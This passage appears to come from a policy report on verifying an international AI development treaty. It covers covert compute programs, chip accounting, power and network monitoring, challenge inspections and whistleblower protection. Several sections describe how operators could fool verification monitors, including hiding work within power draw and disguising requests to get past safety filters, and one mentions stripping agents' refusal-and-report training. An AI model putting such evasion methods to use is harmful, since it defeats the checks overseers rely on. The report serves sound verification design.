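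If a hidden program had 1% of those chips and used them only for agents, it could run hundreds of thousands of agents, or possibly a few million. Even 0.01% might support thousands. Not every agent would be a competent AI researcher, and the program would first need a copy of a capable model. Still, a government that once had to recruit hundreds of specialists might need only a few dozen people, so fewer insiders could report the program.

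However, agents and experiments need the same chips. A program with 1,000 chips that gave 500 to agents would have 500 left to test the agents' ideas. Extra agents could write code faster and choose experiments more carefully, but at some point they would produce good ideas faster than the remaining chips could test them. Automation therefore helps a program with few chips make up for a shortage of people more easily than a shortage of computing.

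*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with a simple model. Economists often treat an AI system's capability as the product of algorithm quality and training compute, so that doubling either one doubles capability. In an alternative model, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Automated researchers might then invent much better algorithms quickly, but a developer would see limited benefit until it had more chips. Adding chips would be especially difficult for a hidden program, because each new batch is another chance for someone to notice.

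Even an automated hidden program would need people to install the chips, repair the cooling and approve the budget. These people may know little about AI and may never have worked in a declared laboratory, so an embedded observer who watched for missing experts would have no reason to notice them.

### How fast a hidden program could advance

The strongest reason to worry less about hidden programs is that those with few chips may be very slow. The most detailed attempt to estimate how slow is a supplement on covert projects to *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, AI developers make their research public, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction.

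The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' side of the plan are carried out competently. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader commenting on a follow-up post quoted the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the complementary estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

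A program with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be huge by 2025 standards, but it is a small share of the roughly 200 million that exist worldwide in the scenario by the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000. The median of 1.5 million does not account for other governments discovering the program later.

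AI Futures Project then has to estimate how much a shortage of computing would slow research. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the computing, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go 6 times more slowly. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a program with 1/*r* of the computing would be slower by a factor of:

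slowdown ≈ 6^(log₁₀ *r*)

The covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has about 1/200 of the computing that the rest of the world uses for AI research. By this formula it would be about 60 times slower, so progress that took everyone else a month would take it about five years. Using the ends of the range instead of the best guess gives between a year and a half and ten years. These figures are only a rough guide, because the estimate was made for a tenfold cut in computing and this cut is far larger.

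The estimate is uncertain even for a tenfold cut. Larsen (2026), in a follow-up post to *Plan A*, says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Larsen also asks how much research would slow if governments stopped only the largest experiments. If it would not slow much, a hidden program could advance faster than these figures suggest.

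One reader objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to simulate many human-like minds at high speed, given a common estimate of the brain's computing power. A covert project might then need only a few months to make a breakthrough. This depends on someone first finding a way to make AI systems learn about as efficiently as people do. If that happened, comparisons based on today's training methods would not reliably predict how fast a hidden program could progress.

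Copying is a more immediate problem for the argument. A hidden program doesn't have to rediscover what others publish, and *Plan A* would make AI research public. One reply to the same objection is that although algorithms would spread to covert projects, computing power would not. The plan therefore limits progress in algorithms and has legal projects advance mainly by adding chips. Larsen would like to find ways to encourage methods that work well only at large scale, since a small program would gain little from them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which makes this seem possible. But the transformer still had an advantage in small models, and it's unclear how regulators could predict which new methods would be useless to a small program.

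*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect programs with little computing to catch up in the long run. If the whole field shares improvements in algorithms and hardware, developers with small budgets eventually benefit too. Secrecy at leading companies could slow this considerably, but would stop it only if shared progress fell to zero. A treaty that restricted research and kept the results of exempt work confidential might bring shared progress close to zero. An agreement that required openness would give a hidden program more ideas to use, although it would also make declared laboratories easier to check.

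A hidden program could save even more time by stealing the weights of a finished model, the numbers that training produces. It would then need only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than training requires. It could also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Larsen lists both weight theft and distillation as unsolved problems for *Plan A*. The security of declared laboratories affects how dangerous a small hidden program could be. Embedded observers might notice weak security, but they might also become another way for secrets to leak.

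The danger of a slow hidden program also depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. In *Plan A*, legal projects keep improving with far more chips, so a covert project falls further behind unless it can copy the legal ones. Under the draft treaty's cap on training runs, legal developers would nearly stop improving, and even a very slow hidden program might eventually have the world's most capable model.

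But a slow program also has to stay hidden for longer. If satellites, records, insiders and intelligence together had a 10% chance of exposing it each year, it would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 12% chance of staying hidden for twenty. As with yearly clean reports, the years are not really independent, so its chances would probably be better than that unless the verifier kept adding new ways to search.

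## Declarations, compute accounting and inspections of undeclared sites

An investigator who searches for hidden data centers from outside has to consider every building that might contain one. Governments can also start from the known supply of AI chips. Manufacturers know how many chips they have made, owners know where they installed them, and a data center of a given size can do only so much computing in a month. If those figures don't match, investigators learn roughly how much computing power could be missing, and occasionally where it went.

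### What a useful declaration contains

A declaration alone can't show that a government has disclosed everything, because a government with a secret site will leave it out. But a declaration gives inspectors specific statements to test, instead of the vague question of whether the state is hiding anything.

Baker and colleagues propose requiring organizations with thousands of AI chips to declare what they own and how they use it. Declarations of use would include models, data and code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would therefore examine them on secure computers that release very little information, perhaps only whether the work complied with the rules. A list of data centers is less sensitive. It could help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite the same risk.

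An agreement that restricts research would need more than a list of chips and sites. Inspectors could compare each part of a fuller declaration with records from elsewhere:

| Declared item | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Chips, by model and serial number | Factory output, shipping records, physical counts |
| Sites, with floor plans and power supply | Satellite images, building permits, electricity bills |
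| Projects, with the computing each will use | Cluster logs, code, results |
| Staff, with the project each person works on | Payrolls, publications, entry records |
| Suppliers of chips, cooling, power equipment and construction | The suppliers' own invoices and delivery records |

Suppliers can help inspectors find undeclared data centers because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. If a government declares five data centers but a manufacturer has delivered large chillers for seven, inspectors can ask about the other two sets. Those chillers may be cooling a chemical plant, in which case the government can show inspectors the plant.

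Even a false declaration helps inspectors, because it commits the government to one account. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign, which gave inspectors a precise claim to test, and their samples contradicted it. Without a declaration, a state could invent an explanation to fit each new piece of evidence, but once it has declared 200,000 chips at five sites, it has no good explanation for a sixth site full of chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a violation, so nobody has to prove what its owner used it for.

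A government that leaves chips off its list also has to remove them from purchase orders, customs forms, electricity accounts and budgets. Some of those records belong to companies in other countries. Hiding the chips is easier if the program bought everything separately from the start, as a careful state would. Inspectors will also find many honest mistakes, which make deliberate omissions harder to identify.

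### Counting the world's chips

Compute accounting starts with a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips retired − chips located

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced. Some of those have probably broken down or gone out of use.

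They treat the remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could have assembled in secret. Satellite searches can't provide such a bound, since nobody knows how much a search has missed. But a bound of a million chips is high, about ten times as many as developers needed for the largest training runs of 2025.

Identifying a chip's owner is also easier than finding the chip. Public researchers had traced only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips (15%) to specific buildings, though they were looking only for large facilities. A secret program could use chips that belong to a well-known company, so inspectors should subtract only the chips they can locate. On public evidence, that would leave about 17 million unaccounted for. Declarations would quickly reduce this number because most owners know where their chips are and have no reason to hide them.

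Even if declarations and inspections together located 99% of the chips, about 200,000 would be missing, enough for twenty clusters of 10,000. Each cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The missing 1% would grow as the world builds more chips, reaching 2 million in the *Plan A* scenario, which has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029. Governments that expect to want a treaty later therefore have a good reason to start counting chips now.

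### What smuggling reveals about the count

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the existing stock to count. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval) were smuggled into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which involved nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false claims, chips that never arrived and smuggling that nobody noticed. Unnoticed smuggling created the most uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. This method gave a median estimate of about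 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. The similar results are reassuring, but both depend on guesses about trade that nobody observed, and they share some cases.

The 90% interval spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000. Selling these chips is legal within China, so a Chinese government that wanted to comply with a treaty could find and declare many of them. But the United States could not tell whether China had declared them all. If China declared 660,000 H100-equivalents, that might be the full stock or less than half of it.

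An inventory can reveal that chips are missing without showing where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Most of the missing 50,000 seem to be a newer and faster model, so they amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them reached China.

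### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have done similar arithmetic for decades. They take the material a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when nobody has diverted anything, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and nobody can measure a tank of solution exactly.

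If a plant handles 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 20 kilograms could be missing without anyone noticing, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore need cameras and seals as well as accounts. Chip accounting has the same weakness, since a 1% error is enough to hide a large secret program.

Chips are easier to account for in one way, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors who can open every server in a room can count its chips exactly. Errors come from false records, claims that missing chips broke, and chips sold before anyone kept a register. A strict treaty could require owners to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them destroyed.

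Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to the end of their lives. The value of a sample depends on which list the inspectors draw it from. Say that a state keeps 1% of its chips at a secret site. If inspectors choose 300 chips from the state's own declaration, the state can show them every one, because it left the secret chips off the list. If they choose 300 serial numbers from the factory's delivery records, the sample will probably include a chip that the state cannot safely produce:

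P(at least one secret chip in the sample) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The state could still claim that the chip had failed. If 2% of chips are untraceable for innocent reasons, such as careless scrapping, the sample would contain about six of these and three chips hidden deliberately, and the inspectors could not immediately tell them apart. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate particular organizations or sites more intensively. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some clusters until the investigation was finished.

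This kind of sampling also requires accurate factory records, which seems achievable for most advanced chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of these chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Records from factories inside a state that wants to cheat are less reliable, since the factory and its customer could agree to underreport. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments halt production at any plant that nobody can track.

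If tracking of new chips worked, a hidden stock could only shrink as its chips wore out. Verifiers would then mainly have to account for chips that existed when the agreement began. But they would never find the smallest clusters by counting chips. Eight H100s are enough for many experiments with new methods, and they make up about 0.00004% of 20.2 million chips.

### Does the declared work add up?

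Once inspectors have located a data center, they have to check that its declared jobs account for all the work it could have done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to each customer:

computing (FLOP) = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The cloud company would add up a customer's jobs and compare them with the hours it billed. Cloud companies would also have to share information, because a customer could split a large job among several of them.

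At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s can do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for only 90% of that, about 10^24 FLOP is unexplained, which is the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run.

A laboratory could attribute the gap to inefficiency, and it might be right. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. A laboratory that achieved 40% and claimed 30% could hide a quarter of its work. They suggest that verifiers could assume the declared jobs ran about as efficiently as good engineers can manage, and calculate how many chip-hours those jobs should have taken:

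chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilization)

Any other active chip-hours would need an explanation. An honest laboratory with mediocre engineers would fail this test, so Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help it become more efficient, possibly with compensation.

Because laboratories control their own logs, verifiers would want independent measurements. They could measure electricity use, since every operation uses energy and a meter can sit outside the chips. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), total power use cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.

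Power draw is also a poor guide to the amount of work. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run the declared job with less energy than usual and use the energy saved for a secret one. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity without raising its total energy use. When they assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the most an operator could hide fell to about 6%.

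That is a large improvement, but if the 6% figure held for a data center with 10,000 H100s, it would still leave room for about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, more than the draft treaty allows in any single run.

Verifiers can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that one chip drew during declared work and programmed a monitor to flag anything different. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes in which training was hidden among the ordinary use of a model. However, the test used a single chip and a small model, and nobody tried to adapt the training to fool the monitor. An operator could also secretly train a model while inspectors recorded the "normal" pattern, so that the monitor would later accept training as normal.

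The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A working system would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

Baker and colleagues propose using network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, to record random samples of the traffic inside a cluster. Verifiers could then check whether the traffic fits the declared job. Taps could read everything that passes between individual chips only if manufacturers redesigned some of the surrounding hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic in and out of the data center instead. The verifier would receive a time-stamped hash of the traffic, a short code that almost certainly changes if the data does, and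 could later ask the laboratory to show that its declared jobs match the hashes. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying results out on a portable drive.

Verifiers could also re-run random pieces of the declared work on separate computers that both sides guard. This would show whether the laboratory did the job and how much computing it took. Without that check, a laboratory could fill a gap in its accounts by claiming that a 600-hour job took 1,000 hours. The work is hard to repeat exactly because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. A cheater might also construct data that makes a short sample look right without doing the full run.

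Much of this equipment does not exist in a form that rival governments could trust. Baker and colleagues write that engineers still have to develop sensors, taps, tamper-proof enclosures and jointly guarded clusters. Precise accounting might require a sensor for every chip. Manufacturers could instead build the monitoring into the chips, but such features have a mixed security record. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical measures until there is substantial progress on these problems.

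If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is being used for, they can ask its owner to turn it off and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten take this fallback from the draft treaty. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but it would stop any safety research running on the cluster.

### Looking for unfamiliar methods in large training runs

Compute accounting at a declared site can also help expose research done elsewhere, if a hidden team brings a new method to a large monitored cluster because it has too few chips of its own.

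Scher proposes a review of training code in which mostly automated reviewers would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The reviewers would need a catalog of methods that existed when the agreement began, and would have to update it as exempt laboratories made permitted discoveries.

A laboratory might ask to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, using code that contains an unfamiliar rule for adjusting the model's parameters. Someone must have tested the rule before risking a large run on it, so the inspectors can ask for the notes, failed versions and logs from the earlier experiments. If the laboratory has none, and its compute accounts rule out undeclared jobs on its own clusters, the experiments probably ran on chips that the inspectors have never seen. The inspectors would then know which laboratory to question, though not where the chips were.

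This inference is only as reliable as the accounts. If 6% of the laboratory's computing is unexplained, the experiments could easily have run on it. There are also possible innocent explanations, such as an engineer adapting an idea from another field or an AI system writing unusual but harmless code.

A hidden team could try to disguise its work by spreading the new method across code that looks ordinary, or by improving the training data and leaving the code alone. Scher expects that improvements in data will be hard even to define in an agreement. Testing models for unexplained gains would give inspectors some chance of noticing improvements that the code doesn't reveal.

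The review can only keep new methods off monitored chips, so it doesn't affect a state that trains its models in a large secret data center. It could also miss small runs, since Scher leaves open whether inspectors would review all training or only runs above a threshold such as the draft treaty's 10^22 FLOP.

Declared chips could help a hidden program without being used for training. AI agents running on them could work through research problems and write code for experiments run elsewhere. Scher suggests using automated classifiers to screen what users ask models to do and what the models produce. But users could disguise their requests, as they already do to get around safety filters. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so the screening would give much confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster in the world.

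### Inspecting a suspected site

If the compute accounts don't balance and the government's explanations are poor, someone eventually has to check in person. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects, declared or undeclared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections.

The strongest precedent for inspecting undeclared sites is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. According to Scher, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any other member state, and the host has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded such an inspection.

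Several governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but none demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of inspection is unlikely to have deterred every serious violation, and governments probably hold back because of the risks to themselves. A government that demands an inspection risks revealing how it found the site, starts a diplomatic crisis, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The IAEA has been similarly reluctant to demand special inspections of nuclear sites.

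An AI treaty could make inspections politically easier to request by giving each party a fixed number every year. Requests would then be routine, much as the Additional Protocol made wider access routine for nuclear inspectors. If a government suspected 20 sites in a rival state and one was a hidden data center, inspecting five at random each year would give it a 25% chance of finding the data center in the first year. Better leads could raise that chance considerably. Baker and colleagues class these inspections as a supplement to other measures because inspectors have to be told where to go, and a well-hidden site may never be suspected.

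The notice period before an inspection matters less for a large cluster than for a small one. A site with 10,000 H100s would typically have 1,250 servers and about 10 megawatts of cooling and power equipment, which nobody could remove overnight, but a single server with eight chips fits in a van. The owner of either could delete the data within minutes. Inspectors should therefore expect to find hardware rather than proof of what it was used for. Because the draft treaty limits the size of undeclared clusters, they could still establish a violation by counting chips.

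### Secrecy and sovereignty

A government might refuse a challenge inspection for reasons unrelated to AI. The suspect building could contain weapons designs or intelligence files, and the inspectors could be spies. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the host accompany inspectors at all times, and they suggest that a verification office could hire citizens of neutral countries.

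Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter, to protect sensitive information. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but logging off the computers at a data center would conceal most of the evidence of how they had been used. Inspectors could still count the chips if the host let them open the servers, so an AI treaty would need to guarantee at least that access.

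Scher suggests international search warrants, which could cover files and computers as well as buildings. Researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so a search might find these records even if the chips were gone. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. This would protect the host from searches without good grounds and make it harder for local officials to warn the suspects. But a host that was running the secret program itself would have a strong incentive to consent only to a judge who was cautious about approving warrants.

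Military sites are the hardest case for inspections. A state that wanted to hide a data center would have good reason to build it on a military base, so a treaty that exempted bases would protect the most likely hiding places. But if Washington demanded access to Chinese bases, Beijing would demand the same access to American ones. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether measures are technically feasible, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may rule out some of them before technical limits do.

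The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host country no right to refuse an inspection. But the law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention allows the president to deny an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security.

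## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Inspectors need an address to carry out a challenge inspection, and for a small program it will probably have to come from someone who knows about the site. Scher is not aware of any method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. But every site has people who know about it, and any of them could disclose it.

Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about an undeclared data center: the researchers, the officials who ordered the work, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, and clerks in finance, procurement and legal departments. Hiding a site can create more witnesses. A state that put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, and that company's staff would then know about it.

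Insiders may reveal a hidden program by reporting it, by giving it away in an interview, or by discussing it where a foreign intelligence agency is listening. Baker and colleagues consider these methods unusually feasible at short notice because they need hardly any new technology. It is unclear how well the methods would work against a state that picks its accomplices carefully. They are also of little use against the smallest projects, because a group of three committed friends with eight chips may never tell anyone.

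### A channel that the host cannot block

Baker and colleagues propose in-person meetings near the workplace, in a building that the verifier guards. A telephone hotline would not be enough, because encryption protects a message only in transit, and an employer could put a camera above an engineer's desk or tamper with the laptop. If only whistleblowers went to the building, every visit would identify the visitor as one. The host would therefore have to send relevant employees regularly, and all visits would last equally long, whether or not the visitor had anything to report.

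The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000 employees, so the visits could include only those most likely to know something. A host might send the wrong people, so the verifier could check names against publications and social media, and ask questions that anyone in the stated job should be able to answer. Any impostor could also report the deception.

Many people at a hidden site would not realize it was hidden. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees compare what they know with what the host has declared. Employees could read the declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen turned away from both sides' representatives. A technician who services chillers at six sites could then point out that the declaration lists only five. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe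 a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code.

These visits mainly reach people whose jobs the host has declared. A government would not send the staff of its secret data center to meet foreign inspectors. Those staff would need another way to report it, such as an anonymous website, a foreign embassy or a trip abroad. Inspectors may still meet a supplier who delivered equipment to the secret site or a former colleague of the staff who has heard about it.

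Whoever receives a whistleblower's report must be outside the host's control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the verifying body run confidential channels that whistleblowers could use anonymously. But another clause requires the body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, so a final text would have to say which rule prevails. Otherwise, a Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese program would be reporting it to Beijing. Removing the engineer's name might not protect them if only a few people knew the facts in the report.

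The verifier then has to check whether the report is true. It can look for power use or chip deliveries that match it and propose an inspection. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve any inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

False reports can do great damage. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council six weeks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The laboratories did not exist, and the engineer later admitted to inventing them. A convincing liar can get the same asylum and money as an honest witness, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that someone can independently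 confirm.

### Protection and payment

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report in good faith, along with their at-risk relatives and close associates. Governments would have to offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and retaliating against them would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues included these provisions partly because the nuclear safeguards system does not protect people whose governments punish them for informing the IAEA.

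Including families matters because a government can threaten the relatives who stay behind. Resettlement has precedents in American law. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum doesn't help people who cannot leave, and a government can quite easily monitor the passports and border crossings of a few hundred specialists.

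Scher recommends paying whistleblowers under the model used by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. By its own count, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people between 2011 and the end of fiscal 2024. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, for a total of nearly $2.3 billion since 2011.

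An AI treaty could not copy the formula, because shutting down a government's secret data center produces no fine to share. Member states would have to set money aside in advance, probably a lot. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked almost $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The average SEC award in fiscal 2025 was about $1.3 million, less than he had risked. Scher and colleagues treat payment as optional, since a government may see it as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

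### What the law protected in 2026

As of August 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI employees, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Existing laws generally protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but many AI risks are not illegal. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

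In June two senators offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A broader bill from October would protect whistleblowers at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

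California's SB 53, which is in force, protects certain AI safety staff who report a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law covers reports to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but not to a foreign inspectorate.

European law comes closest to protecting people who report to an international body. The EU's AI Act extends general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act, and those rules cover reports to EU institutions as well as national ones. But the act exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and a government would probably classify a secret program that way.

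No country appears to protect a citizen who reports its secret AI work to a rival government or an international inspectorate. American law allows life imprisonment or death for giving defense secrets to a foreign government, and Chinese law allows the same for the worst cases of passing state secrets abroad. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs of secret weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, a court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison.

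A treaty could require every member to change its criminal law so that reporting a violation to the verifying body is not espionage. This would probably help in countries with independent courts, but a government already breaking the treaty in secret might ignore this requirement too.

Scher also suggests that leaders publicly order their officials to refuse and report prohibited work. CIA director James Schlesinger gave a similar order in 1973, when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An official who was nervous about refusing or reporting could at least cite such an order.

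### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden program has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they all decide independently. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is:

P(at least one report) = 1 − 0.995^*n*

On these assumptions, the chance that a program is exposed within two years is about 10% if it employs 20 people, 63% if it employs 200 and 99% if it employs 1,000. A program with a large staff would therefore be very unlikely to stay secret that long.

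Colleagues do not decide independently, though. The same security office vets them, they may share a cause, and they all see what happens to anyone who talks. Imagine that half of hidden programs are so well disciplined that each insider has only a 0.01% chance of reporting, while in the other half the chance is 0.99%. The average is still 0.5%, but the results are quite different:

| People who know | Chance of a report in a year, if independent | Chance if discipline varies between programs |
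|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 9% |
| 200 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 55% |

The two assumptions give almost the same chance of detecting a small program, but for a large one the chance falls from near certainty to little better than 50%. Nearly all the large programs the verifier misses are disciplined ones. Waiting doesn't help much with those, since a disciplined program with 200 insiders would have only an 18% chance of producing a report in ten years.

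Compartments, which limit each worker to one part of the project, reduce *n*. If 900 of a site's 1,000 workers believe they are running weather forecasts, only 100 can knowingly report a violation, and the yearly chance of a report under the simple formula falls from 99% to 39%. Showing workers the list of declared sites would partly reverse this drop, because a guard or an electrician can notice that the site's address is missing without understanding AI.

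Automation also reduces *n*. If AI agents did most of the research and only 30 people knew the program's purpose instead of 200, the chance would drop from 63% to 14%. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of training AI agents to refuse prohibited work and report it. A hidden program would need engineers to remove that training before it could use the agents, and those engineers could become whistleblowers too, but the job might take only a few trusted people.

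The 0.5% figure is invented, and it is probably much too high for a state that people fear. Suppose 30,000 people worked on the Soviet biological weapons program for 16 years before a defector described it to the West in 1989. That is 480,000 person-years for one detailed public exposure. Even if another 100 reports reached foreign governments and stayed secret, each insider's yearly chance of reporting was about 0.02%. At that rate, a program with 1,000 insiders would have a 19% chance of exposure in a year.

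Soviet scientists lived behind closed borders and had no official channel, whereas many AI researchers travel, have worked abroad and could find jobs elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that some members of a secret project would fear what they were building. Both are reasons to hope for a higher rate, but nobody knows how much higher it would be.

### How Iran's hidden plants came to light

Iran had been under IAEA safeguards since 1974, and the agency had never cited it for a violation before 2003. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015) describes several warnings during the 1990s. Governments told the agency about possible undeclared work, and Iran let inspectors visit a few sites that journalists had named, but the inspectors could not confirm anything. A former head of safeguards later claimed that staff had suspected Iran for about five years before the agency received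 the decisive information.

That information concerned Natanz, where Iran was building a large plant to enrich uranium. Hibbs credits intelligence agencies with the discovery, and member states briefed the IAEA in 2002. That August, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. The group had the location right but wrongly described the site as a fuel production plant. Some journalists have since reported that an intelligence service supplied the group's information. The announcement made it harder to deal with the matter quietly.

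Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, then went to Natanz in February 2003 and confirmed that Iran was building an enrichment plant, which neither spies nor exiles could confirm. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at related sites. When it relented, they found traces of enriched uranium at a workshop, even though Iran had altered the building. From December 2003 until February 2006, Iran voluntarily followed the Additional Protocol, and inspectors visited more sites, including some military ones.

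Iran itself made the most startling revelations of those years when it admitted to secret experiments with centrifuges, lasers and uranium compounds. Hibbs concludes that good verification depends on the state's cooperation, whatever legal powers the inspectors have. Iran cooperated to avoid referral to the Security Council, and it would have felt little of that pressure if nobody had found Natanz.

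Iran built its next hidden enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that a new plant was under construction. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed the site publicly. American officials said that their agencies had been watching it for years and that Iran had disclosed it only after learning that it had been discovered. Inspectors arrived in late October and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed.

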